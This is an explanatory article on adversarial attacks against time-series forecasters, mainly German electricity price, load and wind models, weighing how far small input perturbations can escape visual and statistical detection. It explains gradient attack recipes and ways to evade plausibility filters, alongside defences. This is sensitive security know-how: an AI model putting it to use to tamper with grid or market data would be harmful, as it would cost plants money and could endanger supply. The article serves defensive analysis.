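# How Small Changes to Multivariate Time Series Escape Notice: Visual and Statistical Limits on Adversarial Attacks

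## What an altered time series is, and who might notice it

An adversarial attack on a time-series model is a deliberate change to the model's input readings, chosen to make its output wrong and kept small so that the readings still pass for ordinary data. Researchers described such attacks on image classifiers around 2014 and began to test them widely on time series about five years later. Time-series models now forecast electricity prices and weather, analyze heart recordings and monitor industrial plants. In all of these uses, a person or an automatic check may examine the readings before anyone acts on the output, so an attack has to escape notice as well as cause a harmful error.

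A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order. A multivariate time series records several quantities together, and each quantity is a channel. For example, one day of hourly figures for load (the power consumers draw from the grid), wind output and solar output in the German electricity system has three channels of 24 values, or 72 numbers. *TSFool* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) represents a series with T time steps and D channels as a table of T × D real numbers, so here T is 24 and D is 3.

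A classifier assigns such a table to a category, like working day or holiday, while a forecaster returns numbers. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) builds a forecaster for Germany's day-ahead market from 2023 and 2024 data. The market then set one price for each hour of the following day; it switched to quarter-hours in October 2025. The paper's neural network takes the coming day's forecasts of load, onshore wind, offshore wind and solar output, plus the previous day's prices, and returns all 24 new prices. The three-channel day is a trimmed version of that input.

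The perturbation is the difference between the altered table and the original, δ = x′ − x. An attack on a classifier either succeeds or fails. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as a series that receives a different label while staying within a fixed distance of the original. A forecaster has no label to change, so success is a matter of degree. An untargeted attack pushes the forecast as far as possible from the correct values, usually by maximising the sum of squared errors. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a false forecast in advance, such as a low electricity price at six in the evening, and minimises the distance between the model's forecast and that one.

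### The attack budget

The fixed distance is the attack budget, written ε. To check a perturbation against it, we need a norm, a rule that turns all 72 changes into one number. Three norms matter here. The L∞ norm is the size of the largest single change, regardless of the others. The L2 norm is the square root of the total squared change, which is the sum of the squares of all the changes. The L0 norm is the number of values changed, regardless of the size of each change.

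These rules can rank the same two attacks in opposite ways. Suppose one attacker moves all 72 values by 0.1 standard deviations each, where the standard deviation is the typical distance of a channel's values from their average. The largest change is 0.1, the total squared change is 72 × 0.01 = 0.72, and the number of changed values is 72. Another attacker moves only one value, by 0.85 standard deviations. The total squared change is again about 0.72, but the largest change is more than eight times as big and the number of changed values is one. On a chart, the first attack looks like slight roughness throughout the day, and the second looks like a single spike.

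The norms are easy to confuse. Alemany and Pissinou (2020), in *The Dilemma Between Data Transformations and Adversarial Robustness*, attacked a classifier of body-sensor data with 22 channels. They name the largest change as their measure but then describe ε as a cap on the sum of all perturbations, which is a far tighter limit. For the 72 values of the example day, a cap of 0.1 on the largest change allows a total change of up to 7.2, while the same cap on the sum allows only 0.1.

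A budget in standard deviations is hard to interpret without converting it into physical units. SMARD, the data platform of Germany's network regulator, reports a 2024 grid load of 462.5 TWh for the country, an average of about 52.7 GW. The regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2025), reports 111.9 TWh for onshore wind and 63.3 TWh for solar. The standard deviations in the table are round figures assumed for illustration.

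| Channel | Average in 2024 | Assumed standard deviation | Budget of 0.1 | Budget as share of average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Load | 52.7 GW | 9 GW | 900 MW | 1.7% |
| Onshore wind | 12.7 GW | 10 GW | 1,000 MW | 8% |
| Solar | 7.2 GW | 10 GW | 1,000 MW | 14% |

So the same budget is a small change to load and a fairly large one to solar. A change of 900 MW is not large compared with the errors that grid operators already make. *Enhancing Energy System Models Using Better Load Forecasts* (2023) lists the errors of German load forecasts from 2016 to 2019, with a standard deviation of about 1,700 to 2,200 MWh, depending on the day of the week. If these are hourly figures, the illustrative budget is about half of one standard deviation.

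Images offer a more natural yardstick for small changes. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) demonstrated an attack with a budget of 0.007, which matches the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store and is therefore close to rounding error. A budget of 0.1 standard deviations has no comparable basis. Kortmann and Cramer, who treat it as the limit of stealth, set it by looking at charts.

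### How an attacker finds a damaging change

Random noise within the budget does little harm, because its effects on the output mostly cancel. An attacker needs to know which way to push each value. The gradient supplies this: for every input, it gives the rate at which the model's error would grow if that input rose slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues turned it into a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

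δ = ε · sign(gradient of the error with respect to the input)

The attacker keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves each value by the full budget in that direction. For example, load goes up by 900 MW at 14:00 and down by the same amount at 15:00.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why this has such a large effect with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m and there are n inputs, the output changes by ε·m·n. For the example day, that is 0.1 × 72 × m, or 7.2m. Random changes of the same size, with weights of equal size, would typically change the output by only about 0.85m. Adding inputs increases the effect on the output without increasing the largest single change, which stays at 0.1. This also suggests why short series are harder to attack. When Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked a classifier on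 85 public datasets, a set of power-demand series with 24 values each was the second most resistant.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single step with many small ones. Their basic iterative method (BIM) changes every value slightly, brings any value that has exceeded the budget back within it, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds a random starting point, according to *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), though some researchers use BIM and PGD interchangeably.

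Kortmann and Cramer run BIM for ten steps, each 4/30 of the budget. In the load channel of the example, one step is 120 MW. If every step raises the load in a given hour, the change reaches the 900 MW limit on the eighth step and stays there. If six steps raise it and four lower it, the load ends only 240 MW above its original value. An untargeted attack also needs a substitute for the correct prices, which nobody knows in advance. Kortmann and Cramer use the model's own forecast plus a little random noise. Without the noise, the squared error and its gradient would both start at zero, so the attack would have no direction to follow.

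This arithmetic explains the spiky trace of FGSM, which moves practically every value by the full budget, however much the model depends on it. When the sign flips between neighbouring hours, the difference between them changes by twice the budget, or 1,800 MW. If the sign stays the same for several hours, the whole block shifts, with a jump at each end. BIM can also change values by less than the full budget, so its trace can be finer, yet it does more damage. With ε at 0.1, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues report an average fall in accuracy of 43.2% under FGSM and 56.89% under BIM.

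Finer perturbations can still be visible. Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, found that both FGSM and BIM often leave visible high-frequency artefacts, or rapid jitter between successive values. They used budgets of 0.3 to 0.4 on normalised data, which probably explains part of why Kortmann and Cramer viewed BIM more favourably. Researchers also disagree about which feature gives an attack away. Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*, blame the low-frequency part, the square waves with abrupt shifts in level, and confine their own perturbations to rapid oscillation. A square wave has both sharp edges and flat shelves, so both accounts may be right about FGSM. Which feature stands out more will depend on the underlying series. For example, jitter is hard to see in a noisy wind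 record but obvious on a smooth solar curve.

All of these recipes need the gradient, and therefore full knowledge of the model's parameters, which makes them white-box attacks. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge and either queries the model repeatedly or builds a substitute model and attacks that, relying on the altered input to fool the real model too. Kurakin and colleagues demonstrated a black-box attack on a phone app that classifies images. An attack can also mix the two settings. Baronov and colleagues describe their problem as black-box, but the basic version of their attack uses the victim's gradients during training and does without them only afterwards. White-box results are the better guide to how much harm a given budget permits, but a poor guide to how much harm an outsider would manage.

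### Four kinds of reviewer

A plausibility check, a statistical test, a trained detector and a person looking at a chart each respond to different features of the data, so one may catch a perturbation that another misses.

Attack research took the idea of an imperceptible change from photographs, but changes are much easier to see in a line chart. Wang and colleagues changed one pixel of a photograph and one value of a heartbeat trace, each by 37.72%. The change is hard to spot in the photograph but obvious in the trace. A photograph shows each value as the colour of one dot among tens of thousands, while a line chart shows it as a position on an axis. Moving that point also moves the two line segments that meet there, so a viewer can compare it directly with its neighbours. Gu and colleagues liken changing one point of a series to changing a whole row or column of pixels.

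Wang and colleagues call their illustration "just a toy case", and it deserves no more weight than that. It compares one photograph with one heartbeat trace, and the comparison is uneven because one reading is a far larger share of a short trace than one pixel is of a photograph. The illustration shows a mechanism but doesn't measure what people notice. The same researchers recruited viewers for separate studies to measure that.

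Visibility also depends on the chart's scale. On a plot 10 cm high, a 900 MW change in load moves the line by 1.8 mm if the axis runs from 30 to 80 GW, and by 1.1 mm if it runs from 0 to 80 GW. Differences are also much easier to find in a figure that overlays the original and altered lines than they are for an operator on duty, who has only the altered one. A small ε therefore cannot establish stealth by itself. Alemany and Pissinou reason that under a small enough budget the trends "will appear visually identical", but they are inferring what a viewer will see from the size of the budget.

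A plausibility check is a fixed rule that rejects impossible readings. It would reject negative wind output or 1,000 MW of solar output at two in the morning, but not an extra 1,000 MW of solar output at noon in June. If the limits are physical, the check almost never rejects unaltered data unless a sensor is broken or someone has made a clerical error. An attacker who knows the rule can pass the check by keeping the altered readings within those limits.

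A statistical test computes a quantity from the series, such as the average jump between neighbouring hours, and compares it with a threshold based on unaltered data. An FGSM attack may leave every load figure believable by itself but make the jumps between them too large too often.

A trained detector is a model that has learned from example series to separate altered from unaltered ones. It can pick up combinations across channels that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a wind forecast that no longer fits the price pattern. It may detect familiar attacks but miss new ones, and an attacker can also train against it. Baronov and colleagues suggest such training as a possible way to make their own attack stealthier.

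### Why a detection rate needs a false alarm rate

The detection rate is the share of altered inputs that a reviewer or detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of unaltered inputs that it flags. Judging a detector requires both rates, because one that flags every input has a detection rate of 100% but is useless, since its false alarm rate is also 100%.

The German load forecasts illustrate the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. On Mondays the recorded errors average 1,518 MWh with a standard deviation of 2,159 MWh, and 95% of them lie below 5,111 MWh. A reviewer who flags every Monday hour with an error above that mark would wrongly flag 5% of unaltered hours, or roughly one every Monday. If an attacker shifts the forecast by 900 MW in the direction that enlarges the error, and the errors roughly follow a normal curve, the same rule flags about 11% of the altered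 hours, only about twice the rate for unaltered ones. A reviewer who tolerates false alarms in only 0.1% of hours would catch about 0.4% of the altered ones.

Pooling many hours would help, because a repeated shift adds up while ordinary errors partly cancel. But unaltered data also contain extreme errors. The largest Thursday error in the four years was over 17,500 MWh, nearly twenty times the illustrative budget. The check also comes too late for a buyer who relies on the price forecast, because the error of a load forecast becomes known only once the day is over, and by then the buyer has already planned production around the forecast prices.

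## Electricity price forecasts: impossible values and a limit judged by eye

Factories that use a lot of electricity can save money by producing more when power is cheap and less when it is expensive, which engineers call demand response. A factory on the German day-ahead market has to schedule production before the next day's prices are set, so it relies on a forecast. Kortmann and Cramer calculated, in euros, how much an attacker could cost such a factory by altering the data behind that forecast. They removed physically impossible values from the altered data and set a limit above which they thought a person would notice the changes, but both the filter and the limit are weaker than they first appear.

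Their forecaster is a convolutional network, which slides small pattern-matching filters over the input table. It has 374,000 parameters, and they tested it on data from November 2024, which they had left out of its training. An optimisation program uses the 24 forecast prices to choose the factory's power draw for each hour, minimising the day's total electricity cost at those prices. The schedule must meet the plant's constraints: a minimum and maximum draw, a maximum change from one hour to the next, the size of the product store and a fixed output for the day. The aluminium plant, one of their case studies, normally draws 90 MW and can vary between 67.5 and 112.5 MW. Kortmann and Cramer then calculate the schedule's cost at the real market prices and compare it with the cost of running the plant steadily all day.

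### Two ways to distort the forecast

Both of their attacks are white-box and use BIM. The untargeted one can move the 24 prices in whatever direction is easiest. The "mirror" attack tries to turn the day's price profile upside down. Its target for each hour is

target price = daily mean − 3 × (forecast price − daily mean)

Suppose the mean is €100 per MWh and the forecast is €70 at 3 a.m. and €150 at 6 p.m. The targets are then €190 and −€50. A small budget will not move the forecast that far, but any movement towards these targets makes the night look more expensive and the evening cheaper, so the factory may shift production into the evening peak. The attacker needs to know nothing about the factory except that it buys when the forecast is low.

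Measured by mean squared error and mean absolute error, the untargeted attack moved the forecast two to three times as far as the mirror attack. With an extreme budget of 1.0, it lowered the whole price curve for 29 November 2024, while the mirror attack roughly inverted the curve around its mean.

### Removing impossible values

The gradient contains no information about physical limits, so BIM can add solar output at midnight or push it below zero. Kortmann and Cramer therefore add a last step that undoes any change to solar output at night and sets negative values for solar, onshore wind, offshore wind and load to zero.

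For the untargeted attack, the second rule can remove much of the perturbation, because that attack tends to make solar output negative. Suppose the solar forecast for nine on a November morning is 600 MW, and the attacker uses the illustrative budget of 1,000 MW from the table above. The attack lowers the forecast to −400 MW and the filter raises it to zero, so only 600 MW of the change remains. At night the forecast is already zero, so the filter removes the whole change. This affects roughly two-thirds of the solar values in late November, when about 16 hours of the day are dark. Kortmann and Cramer say that the loss is large "in some cases" but give no figure for it, such as the size of the perturbation before and after filtering.

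The filter runs after BIM, which affects how to read the results. By its tenth step, BIM may have adjusted the changes to load and wind to suit a negative solar forecast that the filter then deletes.

An attacker could apply the filter after every step, as BIM already does with the budget, and so search only among inputs that pass. This would probably do somewhat more damage than filtering only at the end, because the network is nonlinear and returns 24 prices, so the changes to different inputs interact. If a linear model returned a single price, both methods would give the same result, because the best way to raise that price would be to change each input by the largest permitted amount in the right direction, regardless of the other inputs. Kortmann and Cramer do not report results for filtering after every step, so their figures are better read as a low estimate of what filtered changes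 can do than as a maximum.

### Zero is also implausible

The filter is very permissive, and for load it has practically no effect. It would accept a national load of zero, which would mean a complete blackout, but altered load forecasts stay far above that. Under the standard deviation assumed earlier, even a budget of 0.5 would move German load by less than a tenth of its average. Load is also far from zero in smaller countries. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) used Swiss load data that lies between about 6,500 and 9,500 MW.

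For solar and wind, the filter does change values, but it replaces impossible ones with zero, which is still very odd. Germany's solar panels together produce some power at ten in the morning even under thick cloud, and its onshore turbines are so widely spread that a forecast of exactly zero would be extraordinary.

A defender can therefore count exact zeros in daylight hours. Unaltered data should contain almost none, so false alarms should be very rare, and several zeros in one morning would be strong evidence of tampering or a data fault. The exception is gaps that someone has filled with zeros, but a reviewer would want to find those anyway. The check would catch the attack as Kortmann and Cramer built it, but a more careful attacker could easily evade it. In the nine o'clock example, stopping at 150 MW instead of zero would still achieve 450 MW of the 600 MW reduction.

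Ranges for each hour and season are harder to evade. A buyer could use several years of forecasts to record the normal range of solar output at, for example, nine in the morning in November. That range would reject the zero and most very low substitutes. But if a reviewer flags anything outside the middle 98% of past values, 2% of unaltered values will fail. With four channels of 24 values, that is about two false alarms a day, so the reviewer would need wider limits or a rule that raises an alarm only when several values fail together.

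A limit on rates of change exploits BIM's tendency to move neighbouring hours in opposite directions. With a budget of 0.5, the difference between two neighbouring hours of onshore wind could change by 10,000 MW, nearly 80% of the average output. Kortmann and Cramer also name jumps in the wind forecast as the feature that reveals such attacks. With a budget of 0.1, the same difference could change by at most 2,000 MW, which would be much harder to distinguish from the effect of a real weather front.

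Channels should also be consistent with each other. A sharp drop in onshore wind across the country is worth checking if offshore wind and the weather forecast haven't changed. Control engineers have statistical tests that use such correlations. If a provider issues successive forecasts for the same hour, a buyer can also compare those.

The most direct check may be to compare the forecasts with a second copy. Kortmann and Cramer took their data from a public platform run by Europe's grid operators, so a factory that receives the same forecasts through a commercial feed could check them against that platform. Yesterday's prices, another input to the network, are also public. The comparison can reveal an attack only if the attacker altered the feed. Kortmann and Cramer point out that the load, wind and solar forecasts often come from machine-learning models. If someone has attacked one of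 those models, both copies will contain the same false values.

### A limit of 0.1, from one day's curves

To set a limit on the size of the changes, Kortmann and Cramer plotted the original and altered inputs for 29 November 2024 at several budgets. They judged that a person would easily notice the changes above 0.1, so they took 0.1 as the largest budget that could still escape notice. They did not show the curves to any readers, so the limit is not based on a measured detection rate or false alarm rate.

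The limit of 0.1 could be too low or too high. Kortmann and Cramer had the original curves for comparison, which a production planner would not, so the real limit for a casual viewer could well be higher. An automatic check, though, might detect changes below 0.1. Kortmann and Cramer recommend automatic detection as a next step but expect it to help mostly with large budgets.

How visible a change is also depends on the day. Solar output is low in late November, so a change of 1,000 MW is a large part of the curve. On a sunny June day, when output can exceed 30 GW, the same change would be nearly invisible. But the attack also does less damage in summer. Kortmann and Cramer repeated the mirror attack for each month of 2024 and found that, at a budget of 0.5, demand response still saved the factory money in summer, while in winter the savings fell to around zero. They attribute this to the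 strong midday dip that solar power causes in summer prices, which is hard for the attack to invert.

The table shows the results of the mirror attack for four plants in November 2024. All four use electrolysis, which drives a chemical reaction with electric current; the last makes hydrogen from water. The savings are what each plant saved through demand response without an attack, and the last two columns are calculated from the euro figures.

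| Plant | Savings without attack | Extra cost at 0.05 | Extra cost at 0.1 | Extra cost at 0.5 | Savings kept at 0.1 | Savings kept at 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copper | €81,000 | €1,200 | €2,900 | €60,400 | 96% | 25% |
| Chlorine | €9,000 | €100 | €600 | €8,000 | 93% | 11% |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €3,500 | €16,800 | €401,500 | 94% | −32% |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €10,100 | €40,900 | €785,500 | 95% | 12% |

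At the supposed limit of stealth, the aluminium plant loses about €560 a day, or 0.24% of its electricity bill, and keeps 94.5% of its savings. With an attack budget of 0.05, it keeps 98.9%. At 0.5, the attack wipes out the savings and costs the plant another €96,500, so the plant would have done better to ignore the forecast and run steadily. Kortmann and Cramer put the break-even point for this plant at a budget of about 0.375.

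These numbers support the paper's conclusion that changes within the limit do modest harm, but that conclusion depends heavily on where the limit lies. The aluminium plant's extra cost rises nearly fivefold when the budget doubles from 0.05 to 0.1, and by a factor of 24 when the budget rises fivefold from 0.1 to 0.5, so the damage grows roughly with the square of the budget. Interpolating on that basis, a limit of 0.2 would allow about €67,000 of damage, or 22% of the savings. The claim that the plant keeps more than 90% of its savings would fail at a limit of about 0.135, which is a small margin given that two people read the limit off a chart.

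### Why the larger forecast error did less harm

The untargeted attack distorted the forecast more but barely affected the factories. At a budget of 0.1, all four kept almost 100% of their savings, and at 0.5 they still kept more than 60%.

For example, suppose a plant has to use 2 MWh over two hours and can draw between 0.75 and 1.25 MW. The real prices are €60 and €100 per MWh, and the original forecast predicts them exactly. Running at a steady 1 MW would cost €160.

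| Forecast | First hour | Second hour | Total squared error | Power chosen | Real cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | €60 | €100 | 0 | 1.25 MW, then 0.75 MW | €150 |
| Both prices raised by €50 | €110 | €150 | 5,000 | 1.25 MW, then 0.75 MW | €150 |
| First raised and second lowered by €25 | €85 | €75 | 1,250 | 0.75 MW, then 1.25 MW | €170 |

The second forecast has four times the squared error of the third but does no harm, because the first hour still looks cheaper. The third reverses the price order of the hours and turns a €10 saving into a €10 loss.

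The same holds for a full day. If an attack adds a constant c to every price, the forecast cost of a schedule becomes

Σ (price + c) × power = Σ price × power + c × Σ power

When the plant has to use a fixed amount of energy over the day, the last term is the same for every schedule, so it doesn't change which schedule is cheapest. Kortmann and Cramer explain that the permitted schedules form a many-sided shape with the cheapest one at a corner, so an attack has no effect until it changes the prices enough to make a different corner the cheapest. They compare the shift to a rescaling of all prices. The two aren't quite the same, but when the daily total is fixed, neither changes the cheapest schedule. Real shifts are not perfectly uniform, and some of the plants use slightly more energy per tonne at certain loads, which may explain why the untargeted attack still did some damage at 0.5.

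This also suggests why the damage grows roughly with the square of the budget. A larger distortion reverses the order of more pairs of hours, and the reversed pairs are further apart in real price. The factory then makes more mistakes, and each one costs more on average.

Another possible explanation is the filter, which removes more of the untargeted perturbation than of the mirror one. But the filter cannot explain the whole result if Kortmann and Cramer measured the forecast errors after filtering, because the untargeted attack still caused the larger error. They describe the filter as the last step of the attack, which implies that they did.

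The distinction between forecast error and decision loss, the money lost by acting on a forecast, is much older than these attacks. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022) traces it to Murphy, who in 1993 separated a forecast's quality from its value to users. Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025), in *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets*, compared 192 price forecasts and found only a weak link between the usual error measures and what a battery operator would earn. Matching the shape of the daily price curve mattered more. *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) reports no correlation between gains in accuracy and gains in profit on one of its three markets, and a clearer correlation on the other two.

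*Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets* (2026), however, finds that daily profits from battery trading on the German intraday market fall strongly as forecast errors rise. Traders in this market adjust their positions until shortly before delivery. The result is compatible with the earlier finding because ordinary errors usually disturb both the price level and the ranking of the hours, so a forecast with large errors will often rank the hours badly. An attacker can change one without the other, so average error is a worse guide to damage under attack than in normal use.

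A defender would therefore do better to track how well a forecast ranks the hours by price. *When Forecast Accuracy Fails* (2026) does this for batteries, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how many pairs of hours a forecast puts in the right order. In the two-hour example, the harmless forecast scores 1 and the harmful one scores −1.

An attacker can use the same idea instead of the mirror target, which is only a guess at what would hurt a factory. *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) replaces the forecast error in FGSM with the decision loss, so that each input moves in the direction that makes the final decision worse. Most tiny price changes leave the best schedule unchanged and a few make it jump, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The 2023 study therefore uses smoothed approximations. Kortmann and Cramer expect more sophisticated targets to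 cause larger losses than theirs. If so, a plant would keep less than 94% of its savings at a budget of 0.1, even if the limit itself is right.

### The earlier battery study

Cramer had studied the same problem before, with a grid battery that buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive. In *Adversarial Attacks on Demand Side Management of a Grid-Scale Battery Storage* (Cramer, 2024), the attacker doesn't know the forecasting model or the trading program, and sees only the input forecasts of residual load (load minus wind and solar output) and the resulting trades. The attacker uses these to train a substitute model, then runs FGSM on it, aiming to push the battery towards a constant level of trading.

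Cramer ran the attack for every day of 2019 with budgets from 0 to 1. When the battery relied on a neural network, profits dropped quickly and turned into losses. They fell much more slowly with LASSO, a linear regression that shrinks its weights towards zero and so reacts less to its inputs. But profits with LASSO were also lower when there was no attack.

The conclusion, that small changes could do significant damage, was more pessimistic than that of the 2026 study. The two studies are hard to compare because a battery earns all its money from price differences, while a factory has to buy electricity anyway and loses only a discount. Cramer also set no stealth limit and described no plausibility filter. Such a filter would be harder to write for residual load, which can legitimately fall below zero when wind and solar output exceed demand. Merging the three channels into one also prevents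 a reviewer from seeing that an attacker has added solar output at midnight. Cramer's earlier conference abstract on a battery and a chlorine plant, *Adversarial Data in Demand Side Management*, described the changes as "barely visible to the human eye" but reported no test of that.

### Limits in wind speed and temperature

Earlier studies of wind and load forecasts also relied on how the data looked, but some tied the budget to a physical quantity. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) altered wind speed forecasts. They chose a budget of 0.15 because it corresponds to a change of about 0.5 m/s, which should never change a common turbine's output by more than 10% of its rated power.

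Within that limit, the effect of an attack depended almost entirely on the model. One network forecasts wind power for all of Germany from weather maps. Attacks raised its typical error from 5.24% to 46.18% of installed capacity, but raised the error of models for single wind farms only from 12.90% to 15.30%. Random noise of the same size barely changed the errors of either. Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs explains the gap, in line with the arithmetic of Goodfellow and colleagues. The national model uses five maps of 8,500 points for each hour it forecasts, while a single-farm model uses one wind speed per hour.

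Forcing a chosen forecast on a single-farm model required a budget of up to 3.0, and the altered wind speeds then often took on the shape of the false power forecast. The attack worked only by making the false wind data consistent with the false forecast, so anyone who believed the wind data would have found the power forecast reasonable.

An operator could use the physical limit to detect attacks by running a simple turbine formula beside the network and investigating large disagreements. If the altered wind speeds can change real output by at most 10% of capacity, they cannot justify a forecast that moves by 40%. This check would miss an attacker who settled for a smaller error. Heinrich and colleagues mention that an unlimited attack may produce an obviously wrong forecast, which is a reason to keep the forecast within chosen bounds. Kortmann and Cramer judged stealth only from the inputs,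 but a planner may well look at the price curve too.

Heinrich and colleagues write that the differences in the altered maps are visible but "mostly inconspicuous", though they did not test this either. As a defence, they trained the national model on altered maps, which cut its error under attack to 7.77% but raised its error without an attack to 6.22%.

Chen and colleagues altered only the temperature inputs to load forecasts, because forecasters often take these from public weather services. They capped the changes at values from 1 to 5 °F. With a cap of 4 °F (about 2.2 °C), the average error of three load forecasting networks rose from under 2% to between 9% and 13%, even though the attacker did not know the networks' parameters. Here too, the argument for stealth is that the temperature curves look similar before and after the attack.

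Their simulation of grid operation also shows that the direction of an error can matter as much as its size. When the attack raised the load forecast, the operator started more power stations than necessary, which cost money. When it lowered the forecast, the operator started too few, and over ten simulated weeks with a cap of 4 °F, the grid had to cut off some customers on 27% to 31% of days. The simulated grid had only seven generators and no transmission limits, so these percentages would not apply to a real country. A follow-up from the same year, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019), adds the network constraints and again finds higher costs and cut-off customers.

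The harm a given error does also depends on how much spare capacity the decision leaves. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, simulated the return of power after a blackout, when small local grids have little to spare. Their attack limits both the size of each change and the number of weather readings it alters. In the worst-hit grid, altering four readings made the restoration plan fail and left about 81% of demand without power. When eight readings were altered, the same grid failed because the real load was 2,844 kW, less than 1% above the 2,822 kW the plan had allowed for. Another grid had enough reserve to withstand every attack. Chao and colleagues argue that altering fewer readings makes detection less likely, which is reasonable when the size limit stays the same, but they did not test this with a detector.

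An operator would want to know whether the change is larger than the errors the data normally contain, and none of these limits shows that. *Robustness of Deep Learning Models for PV Power Forecasting* (2026) comes closer, although it studies ordinary errors, not attacks. It tests solar power forecasting models with input changes that match the real errors of an American weather model. The 4 °F limit of Chen and colleagues could similarly be compared with the usual error of a day-ahead temperature forecast for Swiss cities. If that error is often 4 °F or more, a single altered reading would not stand out, though a full day of errors that all push the load forecast in the same direction still might.

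## Forecasters fed by a continuous stream: few channels, few steps, one history

Kortmann and Cramer's price forecaster receives one new table a day, and each load or wind forecast appears in only one of those tables. Many other forecasters run again whenever a new reading arrives, using a sliding window of recent readings. If the readings are hourly and the window covers the last 96 hours, each reading is used in 96 forecasts in a row. This repetition gives a defender a check that works however small the perturbation is, and it makes limits on the number of altered readings harder to interpret.

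### One hour with three values

Most attack methods alter each window separately. FGSM, for example, computes the gradient for one window, alters that window and starts again with the next. Each window leads to a different forecast, so the gradient for the same hour can be positive in one window and negative in another. The table shows this for a three-hour window and the illustrative load budget of 900 MW.

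| Load in GW | 11:00 | 12:00 | 13:00 | 14:00 | 15:00 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real values | 58.0 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 58.5 |
| Window ending at 13:00 | 58.9 | 58.1 | 60.9 | | |
| Window ending at 14:00 | | 59.9 | 59.1 | 58.6 | |
| Window ending at 15:00 | | | 60.9 | 60.4 | 57.6 |

Each of these windows might seem acceptable on its own, but together they give the load at 13:00 as 60.9 GW, then 59.1 GW, then 60.9 GW again, and a past load cannot change. An operator who stores every input can find the attack by checking that each hour has the same value in every input that includes it. A smaller budget doesn't help the attacker, because any difference counts. False alarms should arise only when a data provider revises its figures, for example by replacing provisional meter readings. A revision usually changes a value once, whereas the attack makes it jump back and forth.

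Whether an attacker can produce such contradictions depends on where the tampering happens. A corrupted meter sends each reading once, so the false value enters the history and stays there. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026), which proposes a defence for energy forecasters, considers this kind of access, where false meter readings bias a local forecast and lead to wrong decisions on the electricity market. If an operator instead sends the whole window to a hosted model for every forecast, someone who intercepts the connection can give the same hour a different value each time. The operator's own copies will look normal, so the comparison has to use the inputs that the host received.

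### What a single history costs the attacker

*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* requires all windows that contain a given time stamp to share the same perturbation there, and caps that perturbation at 10% of the reading. In each of ten iterations, the attack adds up the gradients from those windows for each time stamp and moves the reading in the direction that raises their combined error. The paper tests the method on four forecasting networks and three public datasets covering electricity transformers, electricity consumption and road traffic. The windows and the forecasts are both 96 steps long.

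The constraint weakens the attacks most clearly for TimesNet, one of the four networks, on the traffic data. The figures are increases in mean squared error under white-box attacks.

| Attack | Each window altered separately | One value per time stamp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 86% | 3.8% |
| PGD | 60% | 2.8% |
| The paper's own method | | 15% |

To make FGSM and PGD consistent, the paper randomly picks one of the contradictory perturbations for each time stamp. This conversion is crude, so the 15% figure is a better guide to what a consistent attack can do. The strongest attack on separate windows raised the error by 105%. The constraint removes between 74% and 85% of the damage, depending on which of the three separate-window figures is used for comparison.

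For other combinations of network and dataset, the consistent attack raised the error by 4% to 56%. The average was 11% on the transformer data, 26% on electricity consumption and 9.5% on traffic. When the attacker designed the changes on one network and used them against another, the averages fell to 6.5%, 8% and 2%.

Even these figures may be too high for an attack on live data. To choose the change for one hour, the method uses every window that will contain that hour and the correct values for all the forecasts made from those windows. The last of these values lies 191 steps ahead, almost eight days in hourly data. An attacker who alters readings as they arrive would have to guess these values, which are already available in a stored dataset.

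The effect of the 10% cap depends on whether it applies to physical readings or standardised values. Applied to physical readings, it leaves every zero at zero, so the attack cannot add solar output at midnight. But the paper's error figures are typical of standardised data, which express each reading as its distance from the average in standard deviations. If the attack also uses standardised values, the cap is 10% of that distance. A German load at its average of 52.7 GW could not change at all, while a load 18 GW higher could change by 1.8 GW.

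### Smoothness judged from single plots

The same paper calls its perturbations stealthy because they are smooth, while the other attacks add "high-frequency, chaotic noise". Its evidence is plots of one randomly chosen sample and channel. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in smoothness, because picking at random among contradictory perturbations makes neighbouring values jump even when the original attack would not.

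In *Fre-CW*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to avoid jitter by controlling the frequency content of the altered series. A Fourier transform rewrites a series as a sum of waves, with slow waves for trends and daily cycles and fast waves for jitter. Their attack looks for a small perturbation that brings the forecast and its frequency content close to a chosen target, while keeping the input's frequency content close to the original. They plot one series, attacked with a budget of 0.25, that has fewer "burrs" than under the same attack without the frequency terms. This plot is no stronger as evidence of stealth than Kortmann and Cramer's curves for a single day, and the budget is two and a half times as large.

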